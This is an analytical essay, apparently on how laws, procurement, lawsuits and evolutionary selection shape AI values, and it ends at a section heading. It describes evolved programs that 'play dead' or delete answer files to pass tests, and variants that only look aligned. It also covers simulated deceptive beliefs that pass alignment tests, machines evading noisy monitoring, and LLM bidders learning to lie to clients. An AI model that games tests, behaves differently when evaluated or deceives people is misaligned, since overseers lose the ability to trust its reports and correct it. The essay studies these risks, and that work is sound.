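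The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers who had paid to comply early therefore lost some of the advantage they expected over those who had waited.

In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), fines and audits lead AI providers to invest more in safety, but they also lower profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers pay for them. The model assumes perfect enforcement, which Alalawi and colleagues found hard to sustain.

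### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can select for traits in AI more directly as a buyer than as a regulator, because a buyer can choose another supplier. In 2026 the US defence department went further and excluded a supplier over limits on the use of its model.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the department, which had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, insisted on "all lawful use" of Claude, but the company kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for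 the department.

Two courts reached different results under separate laws. In August a district court in California set aside one designation because the law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had only enforced its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, under a law that also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

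Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote that a rehearing was likely because the full court had overturned similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The ruling puts indirect steering in conflict with direct alignment, because a developer can now lose a large customer for training limits into a model. Other companies could also be affected. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that the designation would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

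The selection pressure on Anthropic seems modest so far. The ruling doesn't bar the company's products from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), and the dispute brought Claude a burst of new consumers. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. However, National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Claude entirely because they can't easily separate defence work from their other business. A small developer that sold mainly to the government would have much more to lose by refusing.

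### Whose values governments select

The defence department presumably wanted a model that would carry out any lawful order. Many people would call Anthropic's two limits good values, while others would say an elected government, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. The purchasing rule has the same effect whichever view is right.

Other rules select for values more explicitly. A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Stronger laws and purchasing rules make AI values easier to steer, but not more widely shared. A model that satisfied one government on a contested question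 might well fail the other's test, and citizens of either country may object to what their own government rewards.

### Lawsuits

Courts can also make developers pay for harmful designs after the harm has occurred. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

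Companies changed some designs soon after earlier suits. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company launched parental controls the next month. Character.AI, which faced several suits over harm to minors, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so it's hard to say how much the suits contributed. The changes mostly limited how minors could use the products, which is quicker than changing how a model treats everyone.

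Liability insurance could spread the effect to developers that nobody has sued yet, if insurers charged more to cover riskier designs. Insurers would first need a way to tell which designs are riskier.

### Promises between developers

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed a White House accord on what the government now calls "super intelligence". According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process.

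None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go, and the accord has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. In the model of voluntary commitments, promises work because someone punishes those who break them. Here, the press, customers or the companies' own boards would have to do so. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client.

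A promise that one company makes alone is harder still to keep. In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In November, the organisers of a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. In the worked example, a developer that stays safe against an unsafe rival earns 1.8 per round instead of 30.6, so the model predicts that such promises will not last, but it doesn't show that Anthropic dropped its commitments for this reason.

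In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued instead for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. If the danger is intermediate, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both companies hold back and one in which both race. Patience, greater danger and faster progress in safety research all favour holding back. But even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can develop AI, racing remains stable, since neither company wants to slow down alone.

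Each company would therefore need some assurance that the other was holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The accord's audits could help if rivals learned the results.

Competition law hinders such assurances. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most respondents opposed a formal exemption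 but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The subscribers have some reason for concern, because companies that agree to release better products more slowly might be protecting the public or their profits, and the agreement could look much the same from outside. A government rule avoids this problem, since obeying the same law is not collusion.

### Borders and open models

Each of these measures reaches only some developers. The AI Act covers systems on the European market, the Pentagon's terms bind its suppliers, and only American companies signed the accord. Han and colleagues find that adding developers to a short race widens the range of risks at which rules are needed, because an unsafe developer is more likely to win. A law that slows only the developers it covers may therefore help one it doesn't cover win the race.

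Published model weights are even harder to recall. A regulator can order app stores to remove a nudification app, but it can't delete an open image model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it, and any of them can fine-tune it to make the same kind of pictures. The ban can still prevent many of these pictures, since most people use whatever is easy to get and few will train a model themselves.

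A large market's rules can also spread to other countries, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A developer may prefer to build one version that complies with European law and sell it everywhere rather than maintain two. This is more likely when a rule affects how a model is trained, because a second training run is expensive, than when the developer can comply with a filter that it turns off outside Europe.

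## When helping humans pays: a model of rewards, penalties and dependence

Laws and purchasing rules work through developers, who still decide which AI systems to copy. If AI systems spread with less human involvement, would those that helped people still do better than those that didn't? Samuel Butler thought so, because machines would rely on people. Lo and Zhao modelled this idea mathematically and found that reliance alone doesn't favour kindness.

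General help benefits every lineage of AI systems. If an AI system makes people healthier or richer, they have more to spend on AI, including systems that did nothing for them. Only the helpful lineage gives anything up to provide this help, but its rivals share the benefit. It gains on them only if people support helpful systems more than unhelpful ones.

### The pieces of the model

The individual in the model is an AI instance, the fixed amount of computing power described earlier. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either puts everything it earns into further copies (self-directed) or spends a share c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work (aligned). Instances inherit their lineage's probability of acting in the aligned way, so a lineage is defined by the share of its instances that do.

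Most cycles are normal, but with probability p a shock, such as a flaw in shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown, hits all instances at once. After a shock, an instance leaves copies only if something restores it. The lineage can do some of this itself (h_A copies per instance), and people do more (h_H copies) for the instances they choose to help. In normal cycles, a self-directed instance leaves m copies, and people can add a reward worth a fraction B of m.

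People support an aligned instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 0.5 they support both kinds equally, and at s = 1 they never make a mistake. On average, an instance then leaves this many copies:

| | After a shock | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s)h_H + h_A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

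The advantage of being aligned depends on r = 2s − 1, the difference between an aligned instance's chance of receiving support and a self-directed one's. After a shock, an aligned instance leaves r·h_H more copies than a self-directed one. In a normal cycle, it leaves m(c − rB) fewer, unless the rewards, rB, offset the cost, c.

### Why selection favours a mixture

The average number of copies poorly predicts which lineage will become the largest, because growth compounds. A lineage that grows by half in one cycle and shrinks by half in the next has an average growth factor of 1, but ends up at three-quarters of its original size. Long-run growth depends on the product of the growth factors, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms. Over many cycles, the average logarithm approaches its expected value, so the lineage with the highest expected log growth eventually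 outnumbers all the others.

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, illustrate this with imaginary animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In the 75% of generations when the sun shines, a valley nest produces three offspring and a plateau nest produces none. When it rains, the valley floods and the results are reversed. In a simulation, ten animals that always chose the valley had almost 16 million descendants by the thirteenth generation, but then it rained and they had none. Animals that chose the valley 75% of the time had only about 31,000 descendants at that point, but 174 million by the twenty-fifth generation, far more than any other type.

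The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose shocks come in 5% of cycles, the aligned service takes 10% of an instance's earnings, targeting is 98% accurate, AI systems can't restore themselves, m is 1.5 and h_H is 1. Over 20 cycles with one shock, a fully self-directed lineage grows about 44-fold, a fully aligned one 293-fold, and one with 48% of its instances aligned 419-fold. Yet the self-directed lineage averages the most copies per cycle, at 1.43 per instance compared with 1.33 for the fully aligned one. Alignment works like insurance here, because it slightly reduces growth in most cycles but prevents heavy losses in the rare cycle with a shock.

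### How much help pays

With no targeting (s = 0.5), selection favours no alignment at all, however much people spend on restoring AI systems. The model doesn't consider accuracy below 0.5, but people can reward the wrong systems more than the right ones. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that flattered them, so their choices would select against candour.

Selection favours full alignment if the extra reward for helping, rB, is at least the cost of helping, c. The reward then covers that cost in normal cycles, and the aligned instance does better after a shock anyway. With 98% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of about 10.4% of normal output is enough. The required reward rises to 20% at 75% accuracy and 50% at 60%, because more of the rewards go to systems that didn't help.

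If rewards are smaller than this, selection favours a mixture or no alignment. Take the case with no rewards, where people help only after shocks. The expected log growth of a lineage with an aligned share f is

p ln[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − fc)]

Increasing f raises the first part and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share at which the two effects balance:

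f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

The best share is zero if the result is negative and one if it is above one. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is alignment's value as insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of helping. Leakage is the human support that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. Substitution measures how far a lineage's own repairs replace human help.

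In the example, the hedge is 0.50, leakage is 0.02 and substitution is zero, so selection favours an aligned share of about 0.48. If AI systems could restore themselves at 0.3 of the human capacity, substitution would be 0.30 and the share would fall to about 0.18. The share would reach zero if they could restore themselves at a little under half the human capacity.

Even small rewards in normal times make a large difference. They change the hedge to p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB), which grows as the reward approaches the cost of helping. In the example without self-restoration, a reward of 5% of normal output raises the aligned share from 0.48 to about 0.94.

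### When AI systems can recover without people

AI lineages may become better at restoring themselves. Lo and Zhao let lineages divert part of their output into backup capacity, where each unit of output yields ζ units of restoration. Using the same unit to help people yields r·h_H/c units, or 9.6 in the example. While ζ is below 9.6, selection favours helping people and no investment in backups. Above 9.6, lineages invest in backups instead of helping people, and the aligned share drops straight to zero.

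Alignment can also disappear without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances after a shock, a growing AI population leaves less help for each one. Suppose AI systems' capacity to restore themselves is 0.3 times the human capacity per instance. If the AI population then grows by about 62%, that ratio rises to 0.485 and the favoured share falls from 0.18 to zero.

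Whether alignment disappears for good depends on whether the AI population can keep growing without human help. If it can, human support per instance eventually becomes too small to matter. If it can't, shocks keep reducing AI numbers, which leaves more help for each survivor. In Lo and Zhao's simulation of this case, alignment repeatedly disappeared and returned. This dilution applies only to help that must be divided among instances, such as replacement hardware, and not to software patches, which can repair a million copies as easily as a thousand.

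### Who pays for checking

Targeting takes work, since someone has to find out which AI systems help people. In Lo and Zhao's model, targeting humans do this work, while indiscriminate humans support all AI systems alike. An AI lineage faces the average targeting accuracy across the human population.

In the example, if AI systems cannot restore themselves, any alignment requires an average accuracy of at least 74%. If the people who check are 98% accurate and everyone else is 50% accurate, about 51% of people must check. That share rises to about 81% if AI systems can restore themselves at 0.3 of the human capacity.

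If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, checking is a public good, meaning that people who don't check benefit from it as much as those who do. In the model, targeting humans then have slightly fewer descendants and eventually die out, and alignment disappears before they do. If those who check also get a private benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Below that critical number, there is too little aligned AI to make checking worth the effort. More AI activity per person lowers the critical number, so checking may die out or spread to everyone depending on how fast AI grows.

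Buyers of AI systems have the same incentive as the people in the model to leave the checking to others, although real people don't inherit a habit of checking from their parents. An employer that tests assistants for bad advice gets some of the benefit, because it avoids buying a bad one, but it gets much less from testing whether an assistant misleads other people. A government can solve this by paying for the tests out of taxes, though Alalawi and colleagues' model suggests that regulators also need a reason to do the work.

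### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Under breeder selection, people can also restrict the copying of systems that fail a test. Lo and Zhao examine this in a version of the model without shocks or rewards. If people judge an instance to be self-directed, they cut its copies by a fraction π, the penalty. They misjudge 10% of aligned instances and 10% of self-directed ones.

Four types compete. The self-directed type carries on as before and risks the penalty. The compliant type helps people and loses 10% of its copies by doing so. The third type only appears aligned and loses 15%, and the fourth spreads outside human control and loses 20%. The table shows each type's growth relative to a self-directed type that faces no penalty.

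| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A weaker penalty costs a self-directed instance less than helping people would. A stronger one does too much damage to compliant instances that people misjudge, while those that only look aligned escape it. With an error rate of ε, and costs of c for complying and c_D for looking aligned, the limits here are

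c/(1 − 2ε + cε) and (c_D − c)/(ε(1 − c))

Better evaluation can remove the upper limit on the penalty. If people were wrong only 5% of the time, no penalty would be too strong, because the formula gives an upper limit above 1. But if looking aligned cost 11% instead of 15%, no penalty would make compliance win. This holds whenever looking aligned costs less than being aligned, however accurately people judge the other types. Even the complete control over AI reproduction that Müller and colleagues call for would stop only the type that escapes, and in this example looking aligned costs less than being aligned.

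People must also remain independent enough of AI to impose the penalty. Lo and Zhao add a model in which independence reduces people's offspring by 30% in normal times but saves them if AI fails. If the chance of failure is 0.2% per AI cycle and a human generation spans 50 cycles, selection favours a population in which only about 32% of people are independent. With a compliance cost of 20% and a maximum penalty of 0.5, effective control requires 40% of people to be independent, even with perfect evaluation. If failures were five times as likely, everyone would stay independent. Reliable AI could therefore weaken people's ability to control it.

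### After the restrictions end

Suppose penalties have worked and most AI systems really do help people. If people then lift the restrictions and support all systems alike, helping is again only a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is 5% per cycle, and we ignore rare shocks, a fully aligned lineage shrinks by 5% each cycle relative to a self-directed rival. Two lineages that start out equal will be far apart after 50 cycles, or about one human generation. The aligned one will have 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077 times as many instances as its rival, or fewer than eight for every hundred.

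If no fully self-directed variant remains when the restrictions end, selection favours the least aligned one left. Removing every self-directed system would therefore delay the loss, but not prevent it if new variants keep appearing.

Alignment erodes more slowly if people keep directing help to aligned systems. In three simulated cases, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 over the first 50 cycles after the restrictions ended, although its long-run values were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The median time to approach those values ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles. At three months to a year per cycle, even 600 cycles would take 150 to 600 years. AI systems that also learn could adjust much faster, as Lo and Zhao found when they compared selection with learning.

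The timing of human support therefore matters. If accurate targeting is in place before controls end, selection continues to favour some alignment. If targeting comes later, aligned lineages have to recover from whatever numbers remain. A slow decline in alignment would give people time to act, but could also make the system look stable when it isn't.

### Whether the help is enough for people to survive

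Selection can favour some alignment indefinitely without favouring enough of it. In the model, the human population grows at its own rate, plus a benefit from aligned AI activity and minus a harm from self-directed activity. Both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can grow without limit, the human population needs an aligned share above

β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

where β₊ is the benefit of a unit of aligned activity and β₋ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If the benefit is twice the harm, the required share is one-third. An aligned share of 0.48 would be enough, but the 0.18 that selection favours when AI systems can partly restore themselves would not. If the AI population can also outgrow the human one without help, people eventually die out, even though nearly a fifth of AI instances go on helping them.

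In the worked example, the conditions for reaching one-third are much stricter than those for any alignment at all:

| Condition | For any alignment | For an aligned share above one-third |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting accuracy, with no self-restoration | Above 74% | Above 87% |
| Self-restoration relative to human capacity, at 98% accuracy | Below 49% | Below 15% |

Human and AI population sizes can also affect each other. If a larger human population can restore more AI systems, human growth makes alignment more worthwhile, and more alignment helps the human population grow. In the same way, human decline can weaken alignment and lead to further decline. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 random sequences of shocks from one starting point, and alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one successful run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the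 growth of AI, which gave people time to build capacity. A run with only one early shock ended in human decline.

Butler's intuition holds up best when AI systems can't restore themselves at all. As the human population shrinks, it can rescue fewer of them after each shock. AI numbers then fall, which reduces the harm to people and allows their population to recover. In this version of the model, dependence prevents AI from wiping people out, even if selection favours too little alignment for the human population to grow steadily.

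### What the model takes for granted

The insurance argument works only if failures hit many instances together. If instances in the worked example failed independently, the fully self-directed lineage would win because it has the most copies on average. The argument is weaker when failures are only partly shared. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider an environment that rewards completing a task 80% of the time and following a rule of conduct 20% of the time. If all copies face the same outcome, the fastest-growing lineage has 20% of its copies follow the rule. That figure falls to 12% if copies share an outcome only half the time, and to zero if they never do.

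Lo and Zhao also assume that instances act independently, so that about half of a lineage can help people while the rest do not. Copies of the same model may be too alike to act independently. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were only as informative as about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using forty copies instead of five hardly helped.

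Copies of a model can behave alike even when they have a reason to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name things such as a city or a letter, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Pairs of copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for pairs of people. The models matched less often than when they had no incentive to differ, so they responded to the reward, but not very well.

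*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how alike models seem depends partly on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Two forecasters may both get a question wrong simply because it is hard. The copies in these experiments also faced identical questions, whereas deployed copies meet different situations. A model that always helped in some situations and never in others could produce a stable mixture of behaviour without any randomness.

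If all instances of a lineage acted alike in each cycle, selection would favour either full alignment or none. In the worked example, it would favour full alignment if AI systems could restore themselves at less than about 13% of the human capacity, and no alignment above that. This outcome is better for people than the original model's when AI depends on them heavily, and worse when AI is more self-sufficient. At 30% of the human capacity, the favoured share would be zero instead of 18%.

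The model lets an AI instance choose between only two actions, which leaves out much of what AI systems do, such as asking for clarification, deferring to a person or helping one person at another's expense. Only people reward and punish in the model, although AI agents might also enforce norms on one another. The model also assumes that helping puts an instance at a disadvantage that people must offset with support, but a law firm that pays for accurate research already rewards the system that provides it.

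Human population growth is an odd measure of whether AI benefits people. An AI system that helped people avoid unwanted pregnancies might reduce population growth, and one that harmed people in old age might hardly affect it. The measure is useful for asking whether humanity survives, but it can't show whether people live well or AI respects their wishes. In the model, the AI population can also grow without running out of chips or electricity, which makes it easier for AI to overwhelm people.

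Nobody has measured how often shared failures happen, how much a lineage loses by helping people, or how accurately people direct their support. Lo and Zhao therefore drew 400,000 combinations of parameter values from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming no rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of them. The worked example uses favourable assumptions, with a 5% chance of a shock, which is the top of their range, and close to perfect targeting.

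The 2.4% depends on the chosen ranges, so it is not a forecast. Accurate targeting alone raised it to 10.4%, and making alignment a small burden raised it to 20.1%. Relaxing these two ranges, making shocks more frequent and lowering the required share together raised it to 99.7%. A 20% reward in normal times, with nothing else changed, raised it to 36.4%. But if AI systems could restore themselves at just a tenth of the human capacity and people gave no such rewards, selection favoured no alignment at all in 95% of the combinations.

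## Why selection can produce the appearance of a value

Lo and Zhao treat the accuracy of human support as a fixed number, but selection can lower that accuracy. People usually have to judge AI systems by a proxy, such as a test score, so any variant that scores well spreads, whether or not it has the trait people want.

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid people for dead rats and later, when the corpses became a nuisance, for the tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but soon live rats without tails were running around the city, and some people had started breeding rats for the reward. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call this proxy failure. They argue that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. The failure is often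 only partial, and nobody has to intend it.

### How a good test gets worse

Imagine 1,000 assistants, of which 200 are candid and 800 flatter their users. A test of candour misclassifies 10% of each kind, so 180 candid assistants and 80 flattering ones pass. In each cycle, developers add one copy of every assistant that passes and leave the rest as they are. The copies behave exactly like the originals, including on the test.

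| Cycle | Share that pass | Share that are candid | Share the test judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | 41% | 30% | 86% |
| 3 | 74% | 52% | 77% |
| 5 | 92% | 64% | 72% |
| 10 | over 99% | 69% | 69% |

Selection more than triples the share of candid assistants, so the test is useful. But the pass rate rises faster, and after ten cycles nearly every assistant passes although 31% still flatter. The test also becomes less accurate, even though it hasn't changed, because developers have been copying the flattering assistants that pass as well as the candid ones.

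Selecting assistants that pass increases candour only to the extent that passing predicts it. Here 69% of the assistants that pass are candid, compared with about 3% of those that fail, so each ten-point rise in the pass rate increases the share of candid assistants by about 6.7 percentage points. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) derives a similar rule for selecting on a score. In most of its experiments, the probability of misalignment differed by less than ten percentage points between scores, so selection could have little effect on misalignment.

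The example assumes that the test's mistakes are inherited, so repeating the test any number of times would not catch them. If the mistakes were random, a second test would catch most of them, and about 95% of the assistants that passed both would be candid.

It also assumes that candid assistants grow as fast as flattering ones that pass. If they grew 5% more slowly, they would lose their majority in about 16 cycles, while the pass rate stayed close to 100%.

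### Organisms that played dead

Researchers have seen this many times in digital evolution, where they copy, vary and select computer programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from the people involved. In many of them, researchers wrote an automatic score to decide which programs reproduced, and programs scored highly without behaving as the researchers wanted.

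In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over instead. GenProg, a system that repairs software by breeding variants that pass more tests, was once given a faulty program for sorting numbers. The winning variant always returned an empty list, which passed the test because nothing in it was out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the faulty scoring program then gave perfect scores to that variant and all its rivals.

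Other programs appeared to have an ability they lacked. Researchers wanted simulated animals to learn which objects were safe to eat, and rewarded or punished them for each one they ate. Networks evolved that scored well while ignoring what the objects looked like. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an animal could succeed by eating every other object.

The case closest to a faked value comes from Charles Ofria, who worked on Avida, a program in which strings of commands copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ofria was studying how these digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

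Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. Ofria told Discover (2005) that they had evolved to "play dead".

This could happen without the organisms understanding the test. A mutation that sped up replication normally led to deletion, unless the organism also happened to stop replicating when it received the test's inputs. The fast replicators that survived were therefore the ones that appeared slow during the test.

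Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

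According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), current AI models can often recognise a test and may behave differently during it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

### A simulated population of models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats alignment tests as a selection pressure. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning anything that influences its behaviour. A belief has an alignment signal, which is its effect on the model's test score, and a true value, which is the good or harm it does in the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it improves the score but does harm. Models with higher scores tend to have more offspring, while true value has no effect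 on reproduction.

In the simplest version, the signals and values follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

which is 25% if signal and value are unrelated, about 10% if the correlation is 0.8, and zero if it is perfect.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times. Average final test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation, but average true value rose from −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one, so nobody could have told from the scores alone which populations did any good. The share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to zero over the same range.

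Later versions drew beliefs from helpful, neutral and deceptive clusters. Deceptive beliefs scored as well as helpful ones on average. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the available beliefs, 32% of the final population was deceptive. That comparison probably exaggerates the increase, because a belief from the neutral cluster also counts as deceptive if it scores well and does slight harm.

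Mutation raised the scores without making the models more beneficial. When mutation could replace some of the offspring's beliefs with random ones, the average score under strong selection reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. True value stayed slightly negative and was lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

Eicher then tried to improve the tests, in part by replacing redundant questions with new ones about beliefs that were common in successful models, associated with bad outcomes or poorly covered. By itself, this change lowered true value by 0.060. This may be because the scoring rule credits each belief according to its alignment signal, so a question that probes a deceptive belief may reward the model for holding it.

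Another change improved detection by gradually raising the correlation between signal and value. This cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points and lowered test scores by 0.101. It also raised true value by 0.048, though this increase was only borderline significant. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, raising true value by 0.122 and cutting the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points, with no significant change in test scores.

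Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough, but the experiments don't quite establish this because they didn't test the measures in pairs. Better detection and mutation might have worked just as well without the new questions. A lower test score matters to a developer who needs good scores to sell a model, but users may be better off with a model that scores lower and does more good.

The simulation's numbers have no real-world unit, and its models never lose users for causing harm. Eicher suggests adding a severe penalty for very harmful beliefs, which would show how far bad outcomes could correct a bad test.

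### When the market misprices a machine

Prices might provide such a correction, since buyers should pay less for an AI system that does less for them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines when this works. In its model, firms use machines and electricity to produce consumer goods and new machines. Each machine copies its software onto the machines it builds. An efficient machine builds one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to goods, while a self-promoting machine builds more copies and produces fewer goods. People can't alter the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

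Ely and Szentes ask which outcomes are evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare variants cannot spread. If buyers can see exactly how each machine's software behaves, the efficient outcome can be stable, because the price of self-promoting machines can then fall to zero. A firm that owns one then has no reason to give it enough electricity to build more than one copy. If buyers can't tell machines apart, a self-promoting machine gets as much electricity as any other, builds more copies and spreads.

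In the case between these extremes, buyers see how many copies a machine has built, but with a random error of up to a in either direction. An efficient machine builds one copy, so any reading up to 1 + a looks normal. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is no greater than x. If a machine builds h copies, where h is slightly above 1, and buyers scrap all of them whenever the reading looks suspicious, the average number that survive is

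h × G(1 + a − h)

This is greater than 1 if h is close enough to 1, so the machine spreads. Its gain is proportional to the number of extra copies, but the risk of detection rises much more slowly for small deviations.

For example, suppose the error is never more than 0.1, and its probability falls linearly from a peak at zero error to zero at that limit. Buyers then catch a machine that builds 1% too many copies only 0.5% of the time, so its numbers grow by about 0.5% per generation. They catch one that builds 5% too many 12.5% of the time, and it dies out.

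Ely and Szentes prove that, however small the error, the only stable outcome is one in which machines produce only machines and people have nothing to consume. But the proof doesn't show how quickly this would happen. In the example, even the fastest-growing deviation takes about 140 generations to double. If buyers' readings were ten times as precise, it would take about 14,000. Better monitoring could therefore protect people for a long time, but it wouldn't make the efficient outcome stable.

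The result also depends on the kind of error. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as its size approaches the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with 1% too many copies 5% of the time, and it would die out. The final outcome is extreme partly because the model fixes the supply of electricity, so the owners of electricity keep supplying all of it even when the price is zero. At present developers also choose what software to copy, so the model better describes a future in which AI systems build their own successors.

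*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used real language models to study a market with poorly informed buyers. Agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and a client played by GPT-4o saw their claims but not their true abilities. After one session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its strategy. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% and a Qwen model's from 8% to 44%, although their abilities had not changed. The share of turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 68% for Qwen.

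Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but a single revision can't show that honest agents would fail to spread among deceptive ones. Before the revision, the agents rarely won even though they made false claims in at least 84% of sessions, so persuasive skill must account for some of the gain. The client never received the work, so it could not punish a bidder who had lied about it.

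Agents steered towards honesty also did well, and one, Gemini, won every contract. But they still made false claims, and their strategies sometimes transferred less well to new scenarios. Qwen won 67% of new contracts after honest guidance and 100% after deceptive guidance.

### What the remedies cost

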